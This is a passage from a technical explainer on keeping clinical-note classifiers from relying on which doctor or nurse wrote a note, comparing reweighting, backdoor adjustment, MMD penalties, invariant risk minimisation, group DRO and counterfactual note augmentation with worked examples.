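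Suppose doctor A always records whether a patient's ankles are swollen and never mentions breathlessness, while doctor B always records breathlessness and never mentions swelling. Each symptom is present in 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones, and the two occur independently within each group. A classifier flags a patient if the note reports either symptom. It flags 75% of each doctor's ill patients and 25% of each doctor's well ones, so its predictions are independent of the author given the diagnosis, and its error rate is the same for both doctors. But a patient with swollen ankles and no breathlessness gets flagged only if A writes the note, and a patient with breathlessness and no swelling only if B does. These two cases make up 37.5% of patients (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), who would all get a different prediction if the other doctor had written the note.

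The scores in the two-doctor example with a 70/30 split meet only an even weaker condition, that the error rate is the same under every rota. The scores depend on the author, but with a threshold of 50%, the classifier gives the same answer as the sign alone would.

A predictor can also be counterfactually invariant without satisfying independence given the label, if the data depart from the simple model. Suppose the heart specialist who writes the summaries for 80 of 100 heart-failure patients sees sicker patients, so 90% of hers have a certain sign, compared with 60% of her colleagues'. A classifier that uses only the sign gives each patient the same prediction whoever writes the summary, yet it flags 90% of her heart-failure patients and 60% of theirs. Its recall is 84%, and stays there if the hospital redistributes the same 100 patients among caregivers. Feder and colleagues' appendix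 has a more general version of Lemma 1 that covers this case. It requires only that the caregiver not influence the condition or the medical content.

| Classifier | Same output for the same patient | Output independent of author given the label | Equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a sign that both doctors record | yes | yes | yes |
| Follows whichever symptom the doctor records | no | yes | yes |
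| Scores shift with the author but never cross the threshold | no | no | yes |
| Follows a sign, but the specialist's patients are sicker | yes | no | yes |
| Follows the author | no | no | no |

Independence given the label is the easiest of the three properties to check, since it needs only real notes with known authors and labels. Passing that check does not guarantee that most patients would get the same prediction from another author's note, as *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the output has the same distribution under both values of the attribute (here, the author), but changing the attribute flips every individual's output. No set of independence conditions puts a general bound on how often the two outputs agree.

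Knowing the actual rates helps somewhat. If a classifier flags 75% of ill patients whichever doctor writes the note, at least half of all ill patients must be flagged on both doctors' notes. The share who would get the same prediction from both notes is therefore between 50% and 100%. In the example of swelling and breathlessness, it is 62.5%.

### Does the condition cause the text, or the text the label?

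Which independence to check for depends on how the label arises. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two causal structures. In the anti-causal one, the label causes the text, as when a disease produces the findings that a doctor writes down. In the causal one, the text causes the label. Their example is readers voting on whether a product review is helpful. Medical coding resembles the causal structure, because a coder reads the notes and then assigns the code.

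The independences are derived by isolating the part of the text that the unwanted attribute does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only that part, and the causal graph shows how that part relates to the attribute. If the label causes the text, the predictor satisfies $f(X) \perp C \mid Y$. If the text causes the label, and the caregiver and the label are linked only through a common cause, it satisfies $f(X) \perp C$ instead, so its outputs have the same overall distribution for every caregiver.

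An exception occurs when the text causes the label but selection links the author to the label. For example, a dataset might include a note only if its combination of author and code meets some condition. If the author and label have no common cause and their association is "purely spurious", the result is again $f(X) \perp C \mid Y$. Purely spurious means that, once the author is known, the part of the text unaffected by the author predicts the label as well as the whole text does.

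Confusing the two kinds of independence can do harm. In the 90/10 example, the sign is present in 70% of A's patients and 30% of B's, because most of A's patients are ill. A classifier that predicts illness from the sign alone is invariant but violates $f(X) \perp C$. To satisfy that condition, it would have to flag the same share of each doctor's patients, although 90% of A's are ill and only 10% of B's.

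Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews in which the label caused the text. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", made the suffix correlate with the star rating, and trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one of the two independence conditions. Then they swapped the suffixes. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, the predicted label changed in as few as 1.4% of reviews. With the other penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and classifiers that achieved good invariance were much less accurate. In a more natural test, the mismatched penalty made classifiers more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

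These results are encouraging because independence could in theory have left individual predictions unstable. But a suffix on "the" is much simpler than a doctor's style, and swapping it leaves all the relevant content in place.

### Findings that the author leaves out

The recoverability premise fails when a terse author omits a finding. No function of the note can recover a patient's hypertension if the note never mentions it. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract counterexample that applies here. In a clinical version, half of the patients are ill, doctor A records a certain finding for every ill patient, and doctor B never records it. The finding then appears only in A's notes on ill patients.

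An invariant predictor has to give A's and B's notes about the same ill patient the same score. B's notes about ill patients look just like notes about well ones, so the predictor must give everybody the same score, and it is right 50% of the time. A classifier that flags patients whenever the finding appears is right 95% of the time if A sees 90% of the ill patients, 75% if A sees half, and 55% if A sees 10%. It is never worse than the invariant predictor, so invariance here lowers accuracy without protecting against anything. This is why Veitch and colleagues conclude that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case error.

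In this example, training for the unconfounded distribution works better than requiring invariance. Suppose the notes also reveal who wrote them. If A's note omits the finding, the patient is well, but an omission by B is uninformative. A classifier trained on the unconfounded distribution would give B's patients a 50% probability of illness, the rate in the whole hospital. One trained on the original 90/10 data would give them 10%, because B sees few ill patients there. Both classifiers use the author to interpret a missing finding, which is medically sound, but only the second also relies on how often each doctor's patients are ill.

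A program could always recover $X^*$ if we defined it more narrowly, as the content that every caregiver would record. But $X^*$ would then no longer be sufficient, because a thorough doctor's note would contain further evidence about the condition.

Fawkes and Evans have a more general result that looks even worse for notes. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the author affects everything in the text, the only invariant predictors are constants, which give every patient the same output. But "almost all" is used in its mathematical sense, for models whose probabilities have no special pattern. Medical writing does have patterns, since nearly every doctor who discharges a patient with heart failure will name the disease. The result also covers only exact invariance. A predictor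 fails the definition if changing the author would change its answer for 1% of patients, but it might still serve a hospital very well. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) measures how invariant an already trained image model is.

Other records are a more practical way to fill in what a note omits. Blood pressure readings and medication lists can show that a patient has hypertension even if the discharge summary does not. Feder and colleagues use such auxiliary data in training, but they accept that it may be unavailable when the classifier is in use. The terse doctor's note would then still lack the finding. A hospital that can supply the records at prediction time should probably give them to the classifier directly.

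### When the author also decides the label

Lemma 1 requires that the caregiver not influence Y. That fails in the Canadian family practice, where physicians coded their own visits.

Suppose two doctors there see identical groups of patients, 40% of whom have a certain condition. Doctor A always codes the condition, while doctor B gives half of her patients who have it the vague code 799. A classifier that detects the condition perfectly would agree with all of A's labels and 80% of B's, so even a perfect classifier cannot have equal measured error for both doctors. Its overall measured accuracy would be 90%. If A took over the whole practice, that figure would rise to 100% without any change in the classifier or the patients.

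Whether the classifier should use the author's identity depends on what the practice wants to predict. The doctor's coding habits help determine the code on the invoice, so they are relevant to predicting it. If the practice wants to predict the disease instead, those habits introduce errors into the labels, and a classifier that disagrees with doctor B may be right.

Using independent annotators only partly removes the author's influence on the labels. For their main experiment, Feder and colleagues used notes labelled under the guidelines of the outside test set, so the notes' authors did not choose the labels. But the task was to extract the conditions mentioned in the text, so if an author omits hypertension, an annotator cannot mark it. This also matters for training on counterfactual notes, because Feder's formula gives every version of a note the original label. If another doctor's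 version would leave out the hypertension, the original label is still correct about the patient but wrong about what the note contains.

The author of a note can also influence what happens to the patient. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, a perspective article on intensive care, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) warn that a note that expresses worry may trigger the treatment that researchers then use as the outcome. A program that predicts who will need a ventilator could be partly predicting the team's plan. Martin-Loeches and Cai prefer outcomes that documentation cannot create, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure or rising lactate in the blood. For outcomes that involve treatment, they recommend also requiring a physiological criterion.

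### Judgement in the author's tone

Signs of who wrote a note can be a nuisance or can help in interpreting what the note leaves out, but they may also reflect the writer's medical judgement. For example, an experienced nurse who writes that a patient "looks worse" may have noticed something that no instrument recorded.

Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, measured sentiment in the notes of 27,477 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, 11% of whom died within 30 days. They used a program that rates adjectives and adverbs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and averaged the ratings over each patient's first admission. The mean was 0.072 for survivors and 0.041 for patients who died. Adding the sentiment ratings to a model that predicted death from a standard severity score, sex and type of unit raised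 the AUC from 0.809 to 0.819.

That is a small gain, and it's hard to say how much of it comes from nurses' judgement. The program was built for general English, and its dictionary rates "old" as slightly positive, so it gave a mildly positive rating to an excerpt about a 25-year-old man with seven gunshot wounds. Another excerpt reflects a decision already made, a family's request for comfort measures only. The researchers excluded notes from the last 12 hours before death, but such decisions can come earlier. They also didn't adjust for which nurse wrote the notes, so the average mixes a nurse's habitual gloominess with concern about a particular patient.

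Martin-Loeches and Cai review a study of 41,283 hospitalisations in which none of six sentiment methods improved early prediction of death in hospital. However, programs built for clinical language agree much better with clinicians' own ratings of tone than general-purpose programs do, so weak results from general-purpose programs may understate what the notes contain. Asking nurses directly whether they are worried gives a much stronger signal. They cite ward research in which nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration with an AUC of 0.81. Adding signs of worry to a warning score based on vital signs raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91.

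Clinicians' actions can also reveal their suspicions. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions. The networks received demographic and provider details and the first day's charges, such as those for a chest X-ray or a troponin test, which doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. They received no notes, test results or vital signs. The group compared the results with published figures for models that used full records.

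| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues infer that models trained on full records may also be "looking over clinician's shoulders", predicting what the doctor already suspects. The comparison can't prove this, because the two kinds of model used different patients and hospitals. Charges and physiology may also carry much of the same information, and if so, a full-record model could do well without relying on the charges. The comparison does show that clinicians' behaviour alone is enough for fairly good predictions. The group also describes how relying on that behaviour can go wrong. A doctor suspects a disease and orders a test. The result is normal and she rules the disease out, but the model still rates the patient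 as high risk because she ordered the test.

A caregiver-invariant predictor could still use some of this judgement. If any competent nurse would have been worried about the patient, the worry is part of the medical content and the predictor may use it. The predictor has to ignore a nurse's usual tone, which would disappear if someone else wrote the note. It also has to ignore a concern that only an unusually perceptive nurse would have had, and this loses medical information. None of the studies above measures how much of the signal comes from such concerns. To find out, researchers would need to have several clinicians independently assess the same patients, then compare their assessments with the patients' outcomes.

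One option is to collect clinicians' judgement separately from their notes. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift, and found that the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A hospital could give a classifier this rating along with a prediction made from the text without using its style. Nurses may use the scale differently, but correcting for a nurse who always gives high ratings is easier than finding her habits in thousands of words.

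Another approach is to use documentation behaviour openly as evidence. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, describes the CONCERN system, which treats patterns in nurses' record-keeping as signs that they are watching a patient more closely. Such a system should not be fully caregiver-invariant, because its purpose is to pass nurses' concern on to the rest of the team, but it would still need to distinguish a worried nurse from one who always writes a lot. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that a model giving consultants' notes more weight than junior doctors' may be learning the hospital's hierarchy instead of how worried the writers are.

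### When the loss is worth taking

In the example with three medical signs, a classifier that ignores the author is 8.4 percentage points less accurate in the training hospital than one that takes the author into account. It is 14.1 points more accurate where patients are assigned to doctors at random, and 36.6 points more accurate where the assignment is reversed. The two are equally accurate where doctor A sees 75% of the ill patients and doctor B sees 75% of the well ones. The classifier that ignores the author is more accurate where those shares are lower.

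A hospital group could use such figures to choose between the two classifiers. Suppose some of its patients are at the original hospital, where the rota never changes, and the rest are at hospitals with random assignment. The classifier that uses the author diagnoses more patients correctly overall only if the original hospital has more than 62.5% of them. Real rotas change and staff leave, so this classifier's advantage at the original hospital will shrink unless someone retrains it.

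The guarantee in Lemma 1 covers the worst possible assignment of patients to doctors, which may be one that no hospital would adopt. Heart specialists see heart patients nearly everywhere. If the specialists at a new hospital write much like those at the old one, recognising them would still help predict the diagnosis, and a classifier that ignores who wrote the note loses accuracy to guard against an unlikely reversal of this pattern. That protection is more useful when nobody knows how the new hospital assigns its patients.

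Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. The classifier that predicts from the author misses every ill patient who sees doctor B. A hospital might accept a few points' loss in accuracy to avoid that, particularly if the missed disease is treatable. A single practice predicting billing codes has much less reason to accept the loss, because its physicians choose the labels.

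## What can be done with the notes as they stand?

If a hospital doesn't want its classifier to use the author as a clue, it has to change how it trains the classifier, because ordinary training on the same notes would pick up the clue again. The simplest methods need only the notes, their labels and a record of who wrote each one. They leave the text as it is and either change how much each error counts or add a penalty for relying on the author. All of them can work with two doctors, but they work less well with thousands of caregivers, because few caregivers have written enough notes about every condition.

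### Reweighting

Reweighting counts rare combinations of caregiver and condition more heavily in training, so that the two become uncorrelated. A note by caregiver c about a patient with condition y gets the weight

$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(C=c)}{P(Y=y,\;C=c)}$$

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if caregivers and conditions were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it does occur. Training then multiplies the error on each note by the note's weight. In the example where doctor A sees 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones, the numerator is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

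| Combination | Notes | Weight | Notes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 180 | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 100 |
| A, well | 20 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 100 |
| B, ill | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| B, well | 180 | 0.56 | 100 |

After weighting, half of each doctor's patients are ill, so recognising the doctor no longer helps to predict illness. The medical sign is still present in 75% of the ill and 25% of the well, so the best classifier uses it. At the heart specialist's hospital, the same formula makes her 80 heart-failure summaries count as 12 and her colleagues' 20 count as 88, which are the numbers the hospital would have if it shared its patients out evenly.

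Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove that the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error in a population where the label and the unwanted attribute are independent. Their weights leave each caregiver's share of the notes unchanged, while Feder and colleagues give every caregiver an equal share. Lemma 1 works the same way for both.

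The method's weakness is that it relies heavily on a few notes. In the table, 40 of the 400 notes carry half the total weight, and an odd phrase in one of them counts nine times as much as it would in a common note. This makes the estimate variable, though still unbiased, so a hospital needs more notes to compensate.

If a hospital already has some data from the place or time where it will use the classifier, it can also weight its training records to resemble that data. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, did this with insurance records from before October 2015, when American medical coding changed, using a small set of records from just afterwards. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, the area under the precision-recall curve of one standard network rose from 0.573 to 0.587. Weighting by caregiver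 and condition needs no data from the new setting, but it corrects only the link between those two variables.

### Backdoor adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta developed another method for text, adapting a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to remove the influence of a confounder. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, applied it to notes from two institutions. The researchers give the classifier the source of each note as an extra input during training. When they later use the classifier on a new note, they calculate its score once for every possible source and average the results:

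$$\hat P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Here P(c) is the share of training notes from source c. Nobody needs to know the new note's real source.

With doctors as sources, a patient with the sign has a 96.4% probability of illness if A wrote the note and 25% if B did, which averages 60.7%. For a patient without the sign, the probabilities are 75% and 3.6%, which average 39.3%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier now follows the sign. But its scores are closer to the middle than the 75% and 25% that would hold under an even rota, because they still contain each doctor's own rate of illness. Pearl's formula fits cases where x causes y, but here the illness causes the text.

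There is a more serious problem if the text also reveals the author. The classifier then has two ways to use the same clue, and averaging removes only the one that goes through the extra input. Ding and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the source input by a number v, for which they tried 1, 10 and 100. Suppose the text contains a trace coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, and the source input is +v or −v. If training penalises the squares of the weights, as is common, it splits the author's total effect T between the two in the cheapest way:

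$$\text{left in the text}=\frac{T}{1+v^2},\qquad \text{moved to the source input}=\frac{v^2\,T}{1+v^2}$$

With v = 1, half of the effect stays in the text. In the example, this exactly cancels the medical sign, so a patient of doctor A without the sign gets a score of 50%. With v = 10, less than 1% stays. A large v therefore helps, as long as the author changes the score by the same amount whatever else is in the note. If a missing finding means one thing in A's notes and another in B's, a single input per author can't capture the difference. On Ding's notes, the adjustment made accuracy steadier when the shift went in one direction and lowered it slightly when the shift went in the other.

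### Penalising differences between authors

A third approach adds a penalty to the training error when the network's internal representations of notes differ systematically between authors. Makar and colleagues measure this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of vectors, the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average value on one set and its average value on the other, over all functions in a chosen family. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

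In practice, a program calculates the squared MMD from similarities between pairs of notes. Write $\phi$ for a note's representation and k for a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(\phi_A,\phi_A')}+\overline{k(\phi_B,\phi_B')}-2\,\overline{k(\phi_A,\phi_B)}$$

The bars are weighted averages over pairs: two notes by A, two by B, and one by each. If A's notes resemble one another more than they resemble B's, the result is positive. Training minimises

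$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\text{MMD}^2$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one note, h is the final classifier, $w_i$ is the weight from reweighting, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Both parts need the weights. If a representation records only the medical sign, and the sign is present in a share p of A's notes and q of B's, the squared MMD is 2(p − q)²(1 − k), where k is the similarity between "present" and "absent". Without weights, p is 70% and q is 30%, so the penalty is positive even though the representation ignores the author. With weights, both shares are 50% and the penalty is zero. An unweighted penalty would push the network to use the sign less, which is why Makar and colleagues find that it lowers accuracy.

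They tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The network had to detect pneumonia, and the unwanted attribute was the patient's sex. By leaving out many healthy women, the researchers built a training set in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. These are average AUCs over five runs:

| Training method | Link with sex as in training | Link with sex removed |
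|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each label, without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Once the link was gone, weights and penalty together beat weights alone by about three standard errors. The first row is suspicious because ordinary training could use the link with sex and should have done well where the link held, yet weighted training did much better there. The standard error for ordinary training was also about six times as large, which suggests that some of those runs went badly. The gains over ordinary training may therefore look larger than they are.

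The penalty in the fourth row compares ill patients only with other ill patients, and well patients only with other well patients. It enforces independence given the label, which Veitch and colleagues recommend when the label causes the text, and it needs no weights. Makar and colleagues suspect it did worse because each small batch of training images had too few cases of each kind for a stable estimate.

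The penalty can also overfit, so that a network's representations match on the training notes but still differ on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore measure the MMD on held-out data, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from several environments, meaning sets of examples collected under different conditions, such as different hospitals or years. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. A spurious feature should fail this test, because its relationship with the label varies. The practical version of the method minimises

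$$\sum_e \Big(R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big)$$

where $R_e(\Phi)$ is the error in environment e when $\Phi$ produces the scores. The second term measures how fast the error would change if someone stretched or shrank all the scores slightly. If rescaling would help in some environment, the scores are not the best possible there, and the penalty is positive.

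Suppose the two doctors have worked under two rotas. Under the first, A sees 90% of the ill and 10% of the well, and under the second, 80% and 20%. A classifier that uses only the author and is trained on both periods together gives A's patients an 85% probability of illness. This is too low for the first rota and too high for the second, so the penalty is positive for both. A classifier that uses only the medical sign gives 75%, which is right for both rotas, so its penalty is zero. But the author still predicts illness better in training, so the penalty needs a large multiplier, λ. With the usual logarithmic loss, λ must exceed about 19 before the sign-only classifier has the lower total.

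Arjovsky and colleagues ran almost the same test with images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. Its colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Treating each doctor as an environment would make IRM keep the clue it should remove, which is who wrote the note. Among patients with the sign, 96.4% of A's are ill but only 25% of B's, so a classifier that uses only the sign fails the test of invariance. A classifier that uses both author and sign gives the right probabilities for each doctor's patients and passes with no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance of interest.

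Hospitals make better environments, but only if the condition is about equally common in all of them. Where half of the patients have the condition, a patient with the sign has a 75% chance of having it, and where a tenth do, the chance is 25%. Reweighting the hospitals to a common rate of the condition would remove this difference.

The method also needs enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments carries over to all other environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and r = 10, the method needs more than 100 training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include all the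 neural networks that read notes.

Critics focused on that gap. Makar and colleagues cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, to support the point that a model as flexible as a deep network can satisfy the IRM objective without being robust. The penalty covers only the notes in the training environments, so it would stay near zero even if a network used the medical evidence in notes like those but relied on the author in all others.

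Arjovsky and colleagues call their linear theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But those experiments used simulated data and coloured digits, with one simple spurious feature to discard. An author's style consists of many small habits, which may not all differ between two rotas.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group of examples has the highest error:

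$$\min_h\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group g. Training typically keeps a weight for each group and raises that weight while the group's error is high.

The classifier that group DRO selects depends on how the patients are grouped. With four groups, one for each combination of doctor and condition, a classifier that relies on the author is wrong for all of B's ill patients. A classifier that relies on the sign is right for 75% of each group, so group DRO selects it. With two groups, one per doctor, the author-based classifier is right for 90% of each doctor's patients and the sign-based one for 75%, so group DRO would select the author-based classifier.

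Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the solution to this kind of problem also solves a version that uses a weighted average of the groups' errors. Group DRO is therefore related to reweighting, but its weights depend on how difficult each group is instead of how rare it is. This causes trouble when a group is difficult for reasons that training can't fix. If a terse doctor leaves the decisive finding out of his notes on ill patients, the error for those patients stays high, and training concentrates on them and makes predictions worse for the other groups. Subtracting a baseline for the unavoidable part of each group's error can prevent this, but somebody has to choose the baselines.

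### Thousands of caregivers

MIMIC-III has at least 3,500 authors, so even a single yes-or-no condition produces at least 7,000 combinations of author and diagnosis status. Some are empty by chance. If a condition affects 5% of patients and an author has written 20 notes about patients assigned at random, the probability that none of those patients has the condition is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

Reweighting can't help when a combination of author and condition has no notes, because there is nothing to count more heavily. In the extreme case, A writes all the notes on ill patients and B all those on well ones. Every note then gets the same weight, 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so reweighting changes nothing and the author still predicts the condition perfectly. Makar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every combination occurs. If a combination has very few notes, each of them can get a very large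 weight. For example, if half of a hospital's patients are ill and a doctor with 200 notes has written only one about an ill patient, that note counts as 100.

Backdoor adjustment needs a separate input for every caregiver. If a caregiver wrote few notes, the usual penalty on large weights keeps the weight on that caregiver's input close to zero, which leaves more of the author's effect in the weights on the text. If a caregiver never saw the condition, training without the penalty drives the weight towards minus infinity, and the classifier's score for that caregiver falls to zero whatever the note contains. The adjustment averages a patient's scores across caregivers, weighted by each caregiver's share of the training notes, so if such caregivers wrote 30% of the notes, no patient's average can exceed 70%.

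The MMD compares two groups at a time, and 3,500 caregivers form about 6.1 million pairs. Makar and colleagues suggest replacing the pairwise terms with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a single measure of dependence that can handle many categories. This reduces the computation but doesn't make up for missing notes. If a caregiver has seen only well patients, the sign is present in 25% of her notes, compared with 50% of the weighted notes of doctors A and B, so the penalty would discourage the model from using the sign. Comparing only patients with the same label avoids this, but it doesn't show how she would write about an ill patient.

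When group DRO has thousands of groups, the worst one may be a single note with a wrong label. If a caregiver has no training notes for patients with the condition, that group is empty and contributes no training error, so the classifier can fail without warning on the caregiver's first such patient.

IRM works better if the environments are a few large collections of notes. Its penalty squares an estimated gradient, so random error in the estimate makes the penalty positive on average even for a perfectly invariant classifier, and this error is larger in small environments. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid that bias by multiplying gradients from two separate batches, but the result is still noisy when each batch holds only a few notes. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital, so researchers would have to use its intensive care units or its two charting systems as environments, and the rate of illness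 differs between units.

Merging caregivers into larger groups fills the empty combinations of caregiver and diagnosis, but it can hide differences between caregivers in the same group. Suppose doctor A is actually two doctors with 100 patients each. All of the first doctor's patients are ill, as are 80 of the second's. Together they have the same 180 ill and 20 well patients as before, so the weights of 0.56 and 5 balance their combined patients. But after weighting, all of the first doctor's patients are still ill, compared with only 31% of the second's. A classifier that can tell the two doctors apart can still use that to predict the diagnosis.

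### Networks that fit every training note

All these methods rely on errors or differences in the training data. A large network can often learn to label every training note correctly, which may leave them nothing to act on. An error of zero is still zero when multiplied by a weight of 5, and group DRO has no worst group to prioritize. The IRM penalty also nearly vanishes, because rescaling the scores brings almost no improvement in any environment.

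Such a network may still rely on the author when it reads new notes. In the 400-patient example, following the author gives the right answer for 360 training notes, so the network has to memorise the other 40. If it follows the sign instead, it has to memorise 100. If memorising is hard, following the author is the easier way to fit all the training notes.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this failure when they applied group DRO to large networks. Training error had vanished both on average and in the worst group, but the networks still did poorly on new examples from some groups. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Malign Overfitting: Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance*, where interpolation means fitting every training example exactly.

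A hospital can keep the network from fitting its training notes perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this kind of thing by using a stronger than usual penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The best penalty or stopping point depends on the data, and a hospital can choose it only by checking held-out notes from the rare combinations of writer and diagnosis, but it lacks those notes.

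### An early comparison on clinical data

Before these methods were tested against counterfactual notes, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on two tasks. Neither task used clinical notes. One was to predict death in hospital for 30,680 intensive care patients from vital signs, laboratory results and similar records. The other was to read chest X-rays from four large collections, with a Spanish collection held back for the test.

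On the X-rays, ordinary training reached an average AUC of 0.862 across eight diagnoses, compared with 0.856 for group DRO and 0.857 for IRM. The weakest alternative reached 0.794. One method, which aligns the averages and correlations of representations across hospitals, did better than ordinary training for pneumonia (0.756 compared with 0.718) but slightly worse across the eight diagnoses. The intensive care data were little help in comparing the methods, because ordinary training did as well in the test region as a network trained there.

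The group then added artificial spurious features to the intensive care data. In one version, the networks received a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0 to 20% of patients in the training regions and for 90% in the test region. The AUC of ordinary training fell from 0.879 to 0.305, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. IRM reached 0.347 and the best alternative 0.400. Choosing the settings on a region where the copy was wrong half the time helped far more than changing the method. It raised the AUC to 0.678 for ordinary training and 0.733 for IRM.

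In a version closer to the caregiver problem, Zhang and colleagues left out some patients so that death was linked to the patient's sex, and they reversed the link in the test region. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.766, and the alternatives ranged from 0.750 to 0.782. When the networks also received the patient's sex as an input, the AUC of ordinary training fell to 0.652. Backdoor adjustment also gives the classifier such an input, but then averages over its possible values, a step they did not try.

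They also did not test reweighting or the weighted MMD penalty. The methods they compared were given each patient's region or hospital, but did not use the patient's sex to correct training. Their disappointing results therefore apply more to methods that have to discover the spurious feature than to methods that are given it, as they can be when a hospital's notes carry caregiver identifiers. Feder and colleagues, who had caregiver identifiers, found that reweighting, the MMD penalty, IRM and group DRO all improved on ordinary training when tested on notes from outside.

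In the X-ray test, a network trained on the Spanish hospital's own images scored 0.894, higher than any method trained without them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough labelled data can train its own model. That model would learn the hospital's spurious correlations and would need retraining when they changed.

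## How can one estimate the note another caregiver would have written?

Reweighting, penalties and group DRO use only the notes that caregivers wrote, so they work poorly when a caregiver has seen few patients with a condition. Counterfactual data augmentation adds counterfactual notes to the training set, which are estimates of what another caregiver would have written about the same patient. In HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes*, Yoav Wald, one of the researchers behind the method, says they asked a language model, "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" Dr. Beth's style includes her word choice and her templates, such as her usual tables and headings.

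### A note from every caregiver for every patient

Suppose each of N patients had a note from each of K caregivers. Write $\hat x_i(c)$ for the estimated note by caregiver c about patient i, and $y_i$ for the patient's label. Feder and colleagues train the classifier h to minimise its average error over all these notes:

$$\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

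Here $\ell$ is the error on one note. If caregiver c wrote about patient i, the real note stays in place. Every version of a patient's note keeps the patient's original label.

In the example with 400 patients, doctor A wrote the notes on 180 ill and 20 well patients, and doctor B wrote those on the other 20 ill and 180 well patients. If both doctors had written a note on every patient, there would be 800 notes. Each doctor would have written about 200 ill and 200 well patients, so recognising the author would no longer help to predict the condition. Feder and colleagues prove that if the estimated notes are exact, the average error over an unlimited number of patients equals the error on the unconfounded distribution, so minimising the average error leads to the classifier in Lemma 1.

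The rewritten notes add knowledge about how authors write but no new patients, since the 800 notes still describe only 400 patients. A complete set for MIMIC-III's 59,652 discharge summaries and 3,500 authors would have about 209 million notes, so researchers generate only some of them.

### Earlier methods that changed the label

Researchers had trained classifiers on counterfactual texts before. Some methods changed a feature that should not affect the label, such as a word for a group of people in a comment that might be toxic. Others changed the label and left such features alone. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses a method in which people edit a text just enough to reverse its label. In a set of film reviews, a simple classifier had learned that "horror" was a sign of a negative review. Editors who turned a negative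 horror review into a positive one left the word "horror" in place, so it appeared in both kinds of review and stopped being a useful clue.

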